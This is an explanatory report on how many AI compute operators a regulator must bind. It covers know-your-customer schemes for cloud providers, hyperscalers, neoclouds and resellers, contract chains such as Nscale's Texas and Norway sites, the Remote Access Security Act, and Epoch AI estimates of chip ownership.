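# How many compute providers an AI regulator must bind: hyperscalers, neoclouds and size cutoffs

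## Why regulators look to the companies that run AI chips

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips on which developers train AI models and run them for users. These chips, called AI accelerators or GPUs, do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs about half of them, while Google and Amazon design their own. An Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI hardware. A frontier project, which aims to produce the most capable models of its day, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips, plus buildings, power and cooling.

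Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). They usually get their computing power from a compute operator, a company that controls AI chips in operation. Most operators rent their chips out, though some, like Meta, mainly use them in-house. A government that wants to know who is training large models, or to cut off particular customers, can put duties on the operator as well as on the developer.

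### Renting a cluster

A cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network so that their chips can work on one job. A customer can rent a single server by the hour or reserve thousands of chips under a longer contract. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) covers terms of three months to three years. The main charge is per chip-hour. Storage, networking and the servers that manage the cluster cost extra, and some operators add a percentage for support. The customer logs in remotely, loads its own code and data, and starts the job. The operator monitors the hardware continuously for failures and replaces broken servers.

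Hyperscalers are the largest data center companies, namely Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, rents out AI chips alongside many other products, such as databases, storage and business software. A neocloud is a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts the revenue of all neoclouds in 2025 above $25 billion and describes CoreWeave as the hyperscalers' most direct competitor among them. Many neoclouds started out in cryptocurrency mining, according to Built In's *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush*. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* attributes the steady arrival of new ones to how little they need to open for business, which is not much more than a working cluster, whereas a hyperscaler needs a full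 range of software. Lower prices also help neoclouds. STL Partners' *Neoclouds* cites an Uptime Institute comparison in which an hour on an H100 server cost about $98 at the big public clouds and $34 at a neocloud, or roughly $12 and $4 per chip with the usual eight chips to a server.

Regional clouds, such as Neysa in India, sell compute within one country or region, often to customers who want their data to stay there. Resellers sell access to compute that they rent from another operator. Carahsoft, for example, sells Amazon's and Google's cloud services to US government agencies. Marketplaces connect customers with chips at many clouds. On Shadeform, a customer can compare offers and book them through one account. The research firm SemiAnalysis rates Neysa and Shadeform on the same scale in its *GPU Cloud Reviews*, although Neysa runs chips and Shadeform mostly brokers them.

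The categories overlap. Neoclouds also supply hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Meta, according to the trade site Verdict. So a neocloud can own a chip that Microsoft rents and an AI developer uses.

### Units for chips and for work

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) set its threshold for developer reporting at 10^26 FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of that size would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the chips reached 34% of their peak speed. That looks high, because the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips at the H100's listed peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Gaps like this are to be expected when converting chip counts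 into FLOP, because the result depends heavily on the assumed speed.

A chip's speed also varies with the length of the numbers it works on: halving the length roughly doubles the speed, as a rule of thumb. An H100 manages about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. US export controls get around this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the speed in trillions by the bit length:

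1,979 × 8 = 15,832

989 × 16 = 15,824

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The technical notes on TPP are in 3A090, the export control entry for advanced chips, which the Commerce Department rewrote in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For a whole shipment, exporters add up the TPP of every chip, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. TPP is also used outside export controls. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on the future of AI, leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,000, a cutoff just under the TPP of Nvidia's older A100.

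Researchers who compare companies mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a stock of mixed chips as a number of H100s. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) bases the conversion on peak 8-bit speed. Amazon's Trainium2 chip has about two thirds of the H100's speed, so 150,000 of them equal about 100,000 H100e. Neither H100e nor TPP accounts for memory or the network between chips, and a large training run depends heavily on both.

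### The operator as an intermediary

Rules on AI developers are hard to enforce because authorities learn about training runs largely from what developers choose to report. Governments have dealt with similar problems in other industries by giving duties to intermediaries. Airlines check passengers' identities, and banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duties require them to establish who a client is and often who owns it.

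In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed applying the banking model to compute providers to close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

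In Egan and Heim's scheme, the government sets a threshold in total FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. The operator adds up each customer's chip-hours and converts them into FLOP, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crosses it, the operator collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identities of the company's ultimate owners, and checks these against government registries. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. It reports customers who fit a "high-risk" profile and refuses those whom the rules bar. Although nobody knows a customer's total until the customer has used it, Egan and Heim argue that operators will hear from large customers beforehand, because chips are scarce and anyone who wants thousands of them has to ask in advance, usually through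 a sales team.

Rented chips are also easier to control than sold ones. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) write that once a chip has left the country, the exporting government has little say over who gets it next and none over what they do with it. A cloud provider can end a rental at any moment and knows how much computing power each customer is using. They nevertheless advised against a blanket ban on renting chips to China, in part because the demand would move to countries with laxer rules.

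Egan and Heim acknowledge that KYC has a mixed record in banking. From 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers then began splitting theirs into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. A developer could try the same with compute. Spreading one training run over distant data centers at the same time is difficult, but a developer can train a model partway at one operator, save it and continue at another, so that neither operator sees the total. Egan and Heim suggest that operators share information about customers, which might need clearance under antitrust law. Heim and colleagues propose that operators also monitor how fast a customer uses compute, since a very large cluster stands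 out even if the customer keeps it only briefly.

### Four roles, and what the operator can see

Heim and colleagues expanded the KYC idea into four roles for compute providers. As securers, providers protect the models and data on their machines. Their usual precautions hold off opportunistic attackers but not well-funded state hackers. As record keepers, they retain information on who used how much compute, most of which they already collect for billing. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their usage matches what they declared. As enforcers, they withhold or withdraw access from customers who break the rules.

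The roles differ considerably in what they require of a company. Record keeping mostly means not deleting records. Verification requires staff who can investigate an ownership structure or an unusual pattern of use, and a small operator may have no such staff.

How well an operator can verify anything depends on the data it holds. Heim and colleagues went through the privacy policies of large and small operators and interviewed several of them, with roughly these results:

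| Information | Does the operator have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some operators | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
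| Code, training data, model settings | Normally not | Does not arise |

Operators have reliable records of how many chips a customer rents and for how long. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, that is 720,000 chip-hours. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could do no more than 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of 10^26. The operator can work this out from the invoice without looking at any code. The customer's identity is less certain than it seems, because the account may be in the name of a shell company. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties are meant to fix this.

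Operators usually cannot see what a customer's computing work is for. The same 720,000 chip-hours might have gone into one training run, fifty small experiments or a chatbot serving the public. Operators can ask customers, but Egan and Heim concede that the answers are difficult to check, and many cloud companies advertise that they cannot look at their customers' work. A large training run does leave indirect signs, because it keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software distinguished AI jobs of ten model types with 95% accuracy. In most research of this kind, though, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware and did not try to hide anything. A 5% error rate would also be a problem if every error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. Confidential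 computing, which uses the chip's own hardware to verify some fact about a job without revealing the rest, may offer a solution, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested it for this use.

Some operators, including some of the largest, are not fully independent intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Google trains its own models in its own data centers, and other developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their compute. Heim and colleagues see strong incentives for false reporting in such cases and want extra outside scrutiny.

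### Five companies or several hundred

Both proposals assume that regulators would deal with few operators. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect "a small number of customers for a small number of US compute providers". They named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples, but no neoclouds. Heim and colleagues remarked that far fewer operators are capable of frontier work than there are banks. The market has grown since then. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 providers of rented GPUs in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024.

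Most neoclouds are small, and five US companies own most of the world's AI chips. McKinsey counts only ten to fifteen neoclouds operating at meaningful scale in the United States. If a government cares only about training runs of 10^26 FLOP, which use tens of thousands of chips for months, regulating a short list of operators may well be enough. But a short list may not stop a sanctioned company from renting two thousand chips, because a customer that Amazon turns away can look for a small neocloud able to fill the order.

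A regulator can easily bind five companies that are well known, have legal departments and could all attend one meeting. Binding several hundred small operators, resellers and marketplaces in dozens of countries is harder, and some will open or close before the regulator has finished listing them. The regulator therefore needs to know how many of these smaller businesses a rule must cover to be effective.

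## Deciding who counts as the operator

A regulator has to decide which companies a rule binds before it can count them. This takes some thought for a large AI cluster, because several companies usually share the work. One owns the building, another owns the chips, and others run the servers, sell access to them or train models on them. Google does all of this itself at some of its sites, but most developers depend on a chain of contracts, and nearly every company in the chain could argue that another company is the real operator.

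### A cluster in Texas and another in Norway

Ionic Digital owns a site in Ward County, Texas, where it mined bitcoin until late 2025. That October it leased the site's full 234 megawatts to Nscale, a British neocloud. Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*, a notice from the law firm that advised Ionic, gives the term as ten years. Ionic supplies the land, a building shell and a power connection. Nscale pays to turn the shell into a data center and pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026), a survey of the contracts behind six large neoclouds.

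The legal tenant is a subsidiary, Nscale Ward County LLC. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and deliver the computing power to Microsoft in stages from the third quarter of 2026. Neoclouds generally buy the chips they put into leased buildings, so Nscale or an affiliate presumably owns these. Nvidia has guaranteed the first five years of rent, up to $860 million, because lenders are wary of a private company only a few years old. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days. Microsoft also has an option on more power at the site from the second half of 2027, as The Energy Mag's *Ionic Raises $400M as AI Revenue Tops Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reports from Ionic's stock market filing.

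Microsoft can use the Texas chips for its own products or rent them to customers of Azure, its cloud service. At Nscale's 230-megawatt campus in Narvik, Norway, the likely user is OpenAI. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* describes Nscale as the owner of the data center, so there is no separate landlord. OpenAI wanted to lease about half of the capacity but could not agree on terms with Nscale, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft took the capacity instead in April 2026. Nscale (2026) announced that it would install more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips for Microsoft, which Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) describes as an addition to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the same site. OpenAI now plans to get the compute through Microsoft because it has already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure.

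OpenAI may therefore end up using the building it originally wanted, but Nscale's customer there is now Microsoft instead of OpenAI. Because a commercial negotiation failed, a regulator that bound only neoclouds would have lost oversight of OpenAI at Narvik, while one that bound only hyperscalers would have gained it.

In other deals, the chips belong to a financing vehicle, a company that exists only to hold assets and the debt that paid for them. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have set one up for Anthropic. According to Measured AI, the vehicle uses about $35 billion of initial debt to buy Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic, and the first gigawatt goes into data centers where the neocloud Fluidstack houses the chips and keeps them running. It is not obvious that either the vehicle or Fluidstack sells Anthropic a "cloud service" in the usual sense.

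### Who can identify the user, and who can cut off service

The details depend on the contracts, but a company's place in the chain largely decides what it can know and do. For the Texas cluster the likely picture is this:

| Company | Part in the cluster | Whom it can identify | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionic | Land, shell, power connection | Nscale | Power to the whole site |
| Nvidia | Chips, rent guarantee | Nscale | Future deliveries and support |
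| Nscale | Servers and network | Microsoft | Any server, without knowing whose work is on it |
| Microsoft | Access for Azure customers | The account holder | A single account |
| AI developer | Training and running models | Its own staff and users | Its own jobs |

Suppose a sanctioned company used a front company to rent 2,000 of the site's 104,000 chips through Azure. Ionic would have no way of noticing, since the customer would account for less than 2% of them, and it could stop the customer's work only by stopping everyone's. Nscale could see that the servers were busy and could switch off any of them, but Microsoft would have to tell it which ones the customer was using. Microsoft would have the front company's name, its payment details and a record of every chip-hour, and it could close the account without affecting other customers.

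This favors putting identity checks close to the user, but the companies nearest the user are also the easiest to set up and abandon. A reseller may consist of a website and an Azure account, which are much easier to abandon than a 234-megawatt building with its own substation. If the front company had rented from a reseller, Microsoft would have known only the reseller. A 2024 US proposal would have made cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer checks.

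Insolvency could also quickly change who counts as the operator. If Microsoft used its right to take over the Ward County lease, it would become the building's tenant as well as the seller of access, and a regulator's register listing Nscale as the operator would be out of date within a month.

### Four parties a rule could bind

Chip owners are fairly easy to trace, because every chip has a buyer. A rule for owners would cover Meta, Google and any AI developer with its own machines. It would miss resellers, since they own no chips. It would also put duties on companies badly placed to carry them out. The vehicle that holds Anthropic's chips may have no engineers, and the owner of the chips in Texas cannot see who uses them beyond Microsoft.

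"Facility operator" can mean either the owner of the building or the company that runs the servers. Building owners are a poor choice for know-your-customer (KYC) duties. CoreWeave leases essentially all of its 49 data centers, so a rule for building owners would split the duties for one large operator among many landlords. In Abilene, Texas, the neocloud Crusoe developed a campus that serves OpenAI. In October 2024, almost a year before the campus went live, Crusoe sold 92.3% of the joint venture behind it to a real estate arm of the investment firm Blue Owl. A duty on the campus's owner would therefore fall mostly on a property investor, not on Oracle, which installs the chips and runs its cloud on them.

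Land records would not help the regulator much either. Fluidstack leases each of its five US sites through a separate company, and Measured AI found almost no trace of Fluidstack in the county records for those sites. Whichever party a rule binds, it should treat companies under common control as one, because otherwise Fluidstack would count as five small operators.

If "facility operator" means the company that runs the servers, the rule binds Oracle at Abilene and Nscale in Ward County. This reading is better because these companies can measure use and shut machines down. But Microsoft, the only company that knows the customers, would have no duties over the Texas chips.

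Sellers of access do know their customers, and a rule for "cloud providers" would normally aim at them. It would bind Microsoft for the Texas chips and could include resellers and marketplaces. It would miss companies that use their own chips, such as Meta. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. These are its median estimates of the compute that five frontier developers were using in December 2025:

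| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Parent company |

The three developers with a parent company that owns chips account for about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100e, or 52%. A regulator might cover Google DeepMind by treating it as a customer of Google's cloud, but that would still leave out Meta and SpaceXAI, with 26%. Both percentages are rough, since Epoch AI's range for Meta alone runs from 606,000 to 1,638,000 and Meta also rents some compute from neoclouds. Even so, a rule that applied only to cloud sales could miss a large part of frontier development, including some of the companies best able to train a dangerous model.

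The last candidate is the user. A duty on AI developers reaches OpenAI and Anthropic directly, even though they own very little of the hardware they use and however many companies are between them and the chips' owner. This works for developers that the government already knows about and can take to court. But a company that hides behind a front company will not register itself, and finding such companies was a major reason for regulating operators.

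No single choice covers everything, but two together come close. A rule could bind every company that controls AI chips in operation, whether for its own use or for customers, and every company that sells access to chips another company controls. In Ward County, this would bind Nscale and Microsoft but leave out Ionic and Nvidia. It would also cover Meta and resellers. The operator of Anthropic's leased chips would be whichever company controls the machines, Fluidstack or Anthropic.

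The drawback of this definition is a longer list, because it includes every small reseller and counts the Texas chips under two companies. Whether the regulator has to deal with every company on the list depends on how the companies rent from each other.

### When operators rent from each other

Much of what neoclouds sell goes to hyperscalers. Microsoft is a major customer of five of the six neoclouds in Measured AI's survey, and it accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Nscale plans to deliver nearly 192,000 GB300 chips to Microsoft, with about 104,000 in Texas, 52,000 in Norway, 23,000 in the UK and 12,600 in Portugal. If Microsoft has to identify everyone who uses the chips it rents, a regulator can cover these chips without imposing a separate duty on Nscale.

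This can also help a regulator oversee computing power located abroad. The United States has little direct authority over a British company's data center in Norway, but it has plenty over Microsoft. A duty that applies to the access Microsoft sells, wherever the chips are, would also cover customers using the Narvik data center.

The shortcut may cover most of Nscale's business, but it leaves out about a third of CoreWeave's. In early 2026 CoreWeave had more than a gigawatt of power in use. If that power were divided in the same way as the previous year's revenue, the third that did not go to Microsoft would be over 300 megawatts, which is more than the original Ward County lease. This comparison is rough because prices differ between contracts.

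CoreWeave's newer contracts are also with customers other than Microsoft. OpenAI has committed about $22.4 billion directly to CoreWeave, and the trading firm Jane Street has committed $6 billion. No hyperscaler stands between CoreWeave and the user in those deals, so only CoreWeave can do the checking. Meta has committed about $21 billion. Meta is a hyperscaler, but here it is the user, so a rule for cloud providers would not bind it.

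The shortcut fails for Fluidstack. Google has guaranteed the lease payments at all five of Fluidstack's US sites, but guaranteeing rent does not let it see who logs in. Fluidstack's main customer is Anthropic. Neoclouds also rent from each other. IREN, a former bitcoin miner that now sells computing power, counts Fluidstack among its customers. A regulator that left IREN off the list because a bigger company was responsible for its customers would have to make sure that Fluidstack was on it.

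The regulator therefore needs to look at contracts as well as companies. It could exempt a neocloud from identifying the users of capacity it rents to a bound company, but keep the duty for the rest of its capacity. The neocloud would report how much capacity falls into each category. CoreWeave could not use its Microsoft contract as an excuse for not checking its other customers.

Nesting can also leave a gap, even if every company in the chain is honest. Nscale checks its customer, Microsoft, and Microsoft checks its own customer, which might be a properly registered reseller in Singapore. If no rule binds the reseller, it may check only that its customer's credit card works. Each company then knows its direct customer in the ordinary commercial sense, but none of them knows who is training the model.

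Vague wording makes this worse. Microsoft can say that a rule binding "the operator of the computing infrastructure" applies to Nscale, which runs the servers, and Nscale can say that a rule binding "the provider of the cloud service" applies to Microsoft. Each may believe the other does the checking. A rule can prevent this by giving the duty to the company that sells to the final user and making its supplier confirm that the seller is bound. If the seller is not bound, the supplier must identify the users itself or refuse the business. Each company then needs to know only whether its own customer will use the compute or resell it, and doesn't have to investigate the whole chain.

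### SpaceX as a landlord

Lists of company types go out of date. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer formerly called xAI, built very large data centers for its own models. Regulators writing a rule for cloud providers in 2025 would have had little reason to include SpaceX. By September 2026, the company was renting some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

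SpaceX owns chips, uses them and sells access to them, so its duties could differ for each part of its fleet. Only SpaceX can report on its own training runs. Both SpaceX and Anthropic could report on the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, but the two companies compete, and Anthropic may not want SpaceX to learn more about its work than the contract requires. That is a reason for Anthropic to send sensitive details straight to the regulator and for SpaceX to report only chip counts and hours.

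Hyperscalers usually sell compute, but in Google's rental from SpaceX the hyperscaler is the customer. If Google uses the chips for its own models, SpaceX is dealing with the final user. If Google resells the capacity, the users are Google's cloud customers, and SpaceX knows no more about who they are than Nscale does in Texas. The regulator cannot tell which is the case from the tenant's name. A definition based on activities, such as controlling chips or selling access to them, would have covered the new business from the day SpaceX signed its first outside customer.

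### The Remote Access Security Act

The US Congress has been working on its own definition, meant to close the gap in export controls that has let Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, contributed to this gap in 2009, when it took the view that a company supplying computing power is not the exporter if a customer sends the results abroad. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes that opinion and two later ones that also spared cloud companies. BIS was thinking of exports of data and software. When computing power itself became the sensitive good, cloud companies had no general duty to refuse customers, even though they were best placed to do so.

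The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access. Senator Dave McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center. The House and the Senate have different texts. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) has the House version along with the floor debate, and the other column follows the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025):

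| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including companies with an ultimate parent there |
| What they access | Any item under US jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| By what route | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | "Infrastructure as a Service" only |
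| From where | Anywhere other than the item's location | The same, but only from outside the United States |
| Finding by the Commerce Secretary | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The House and Senate texts differ on which foreigners they cover, and members of Congress have confused the two. In the House debate, Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told colleagues that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from four countries. That limit is in the Senate text. The bill before the House covered foreigners of every nationality, although BIS could choose to regulate only some of them.

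The two versions also treat in-house clusters differently. Under the House text, a British engineer at Meta who logs in to a US cluster from London could count as a foreign person with remote access, if the Secretary found a serious risk. The Senate text applies only when a person from one of the four countries uses a cloud infrastructure service, so it probably doesn't cover Meta's own use. It also doesn't cover a Chinese company's staff who log in from an office in California.

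Neither text specifies which company in a chain must apply for the license. The Senate version gives BIS power over "the provision of remote access", which suggests that the seller would apply. The House version refers to access by a foreign person, and its penalties cover both those who gain access and those who provide it. If a Chinese company rented the Ward County chips from Microsoft, Microsoft would clearly be providing access. Nscale could argue that it provides access only to Microsoft, an American company. BIS would have to settle this in its regulations.

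The House definition includes access on a "negligent" basis. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reads this as requiring at least negligence about the fact that someone is using the item remotely. This might make it riskier for a neocloud not to ask what its customers do with the capacity, though the bill says it does not lower the standard for criminal liability.

The think tank IAPS objects to the Senate's phrase "Infrastructure as a Service", which is one of three levels of cloud service defined by the US standards agency NIST. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare computing capacity and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider also supplies and manages the tools, and the customer brings its own code or data. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program. A company can train a model on either of the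 first two. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that the Senate text would let BIS stop a Chinese company from renting bare servers, but not from training the same model on the same chips through a managed platform.

This looks like a serious flaw. Large clouds sell both kinds of service on the same hardware, and a smaller seller that wanted to keep its Chinese customers could add a training tool to its servers and call the result a platform. IAPS proposes adding platform services to the definition, including any managed service on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The proposal would keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List. IAPS says the flaw could affect the compute that China rents remotely, reportedly 670,000 H100e, which would raise China's supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%.

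The argument for a narrow text is that a broad one gives the government power over much more than chips. According to IAPS, the House version appears to cover software as a service, which could let BIS decide which foreigners may use American AI models. The law would then cover many companies that only offer a chatbot or a writing tool built on someone else's model, few of which control any chips. IAPS does not rule out giving BIS this power, but it wants Congress to set clear limits if it does so. For a law about compute, stopping at the platform level seems better, because that covers the services on which a customer can train a model and leaves out most ordinary software.

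The House passed its version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It had passed an earlier one in September 2024, but that stalled in the Senate. The current Senate bill dates from December 2025 and went to the Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. At the end of July 2026 it was still waiting for a vote, and Freshfields thought that Congress might pass it as part of the annual defense bill. If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has used its existing power over the chips themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the department's November 2026 rule requires companies to get a license to export or transfer chips if they know that a data center will use them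 to serve certain foreign customers.

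## Counting the operators and measuring their shares

No public register lists every company that controls AI chips or sells access to them, so a regulator has to compile one from several sources. It can identify the largest owners from chip makers' sales and the largest sellers of access from cloud revenue. Many of the small firms appear only in directories that analysts compile for chip renters. The regulator then has to remove duplicates, such as the five companies through which Fluidstack leases its US sites.

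Companies rank very differently depending on the record. The table sets ownership estimates from Epoch AI beside the cloud market shares that Synergy Research Group published for the third quarter of 2026, which Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports for the trade magazine CRN:

| Company | Share of world AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
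|---|---|---|
| Google | About 25% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% to 12% | None |
| CoreWeave | About 4% | 2% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | About 3% | 3% |
| Anthropic | Close to zero | 2% |

Meta sells no cloud services, so it is missing from the revenue ranking, while Anthropic is in it because it sells access to its models. Counting firms instead gives Google the same weight as a startup with one rack of servers.

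### Chips owned

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owns the most, about 5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers.

Buyers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates how many of each type were sold from the chip makers' revenue and average prices. It then converts these numbers into H100e and divides them among the buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign, because neither company is known to have delivered any to outside owners before 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips in a single category for Chinese companies.

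Nvidia's chips are harder to allocate. The company regularly discloses what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half from the top four or five. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI then compares the results with what each company spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta to about 13%. It gives Microsoft 21%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%.

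A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers get a discount. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* is the discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is:

(1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*)

SemiAnalysis puts the discount at 5% to 10%. With a market share of 50%, the formula gives a multiplier of 1.03 to 1.06, so Epoch AI adds 3% to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts.

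Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's computing capacity from its electric power. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It had added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divided the added power by the estimated consumption of newer chips to get a total of about 781,000 H100e in operation. With chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, the total is about 852,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. A regulator could use the same method for any operator whose power supply it knows.

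All of these figures are medians from simulations that vary the uncertain inputs many times. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100e and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the errors are partly linked. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, nearly all of Nvidia's customers also own more than estimated, so their shares change less than their chip counts.

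Epoch AI uses "owner" loosely, to mean the company that controls the chips. It attributes rented chips to the cloud company and ignores most joint ventures and financing vehicles. This definition suits a regulator looking for operators better than a strict legal one would. The dataset leaves out some chips, including hundreds of thousands of Meta's own design, so the hyperscalers' real share may be slightly higher.

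### What the largest owners leave over

About 20 million H100e had left the chip makers by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Subtracting the known owners gives an estimate of what everyone else has:

| | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| World total | 20.0 |
| Five hyperscalers (71%) | −14.2 |
| Chinese owners (just over 5%) | −1.05 |
| xAI | −0.55 |
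| **Everyone else** | **4.2** |
| CoreWeave | −0.85 |
| Tesla | −0.12 |
| Chips smuggled into China | −0.3 to −1.6 |
| **All remaining owners** | **1.6 to 2.9** |

The first subtotal, roughly 4 million H100e, agrees with another Epoch AI estimate, that owners other than the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave hold about a quarter of Nvidia compute. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of the 20 million H100e, so Nvidia chips account for at most 16 million, and a quarter of that is at most 4 million. Subtracting CoreWeave from the table's subtotal leaves about 3.4 million for the other owners.

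The remainder is a difference between large numbers, so small errors in them can change it a lot. The range for Google's TPUs alone spans 1.4 million H100e, a third of the first subtotal. In a newsletter about the new dataset, Epoch AI gave the hyperscalers' share as "about two-thirds", which would raise the 4.2 million to about 5.1 million. The total also counts all chips sold, including those not yet running. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

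Smuggled chips affect the long tail most. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The figure for Chinese owners excludes these chips, so they remain in the long tail's 4.2 million. At the high end, more than a third of the compute that seems to belong to small operators would be held by owners who are hiding it and would not come forward under a duty to register.

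It is not clear who owns the last 1.6 to 2.9 million. Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips among them and that there are "at least dozens" of such companies. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to chips, those 15 have less than 850,000 H100e between them. But Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data center revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own. That is probably a million H100e or more, since the world's stock grew by about 13 million that year and Nvidia supplied most of the increase. Both figures could be right if much of the sovereign compute is in Asia or belongs to companies other than neoclouds. Otherwise, CoreWeave's lead may be smaller than the estimate suggests.

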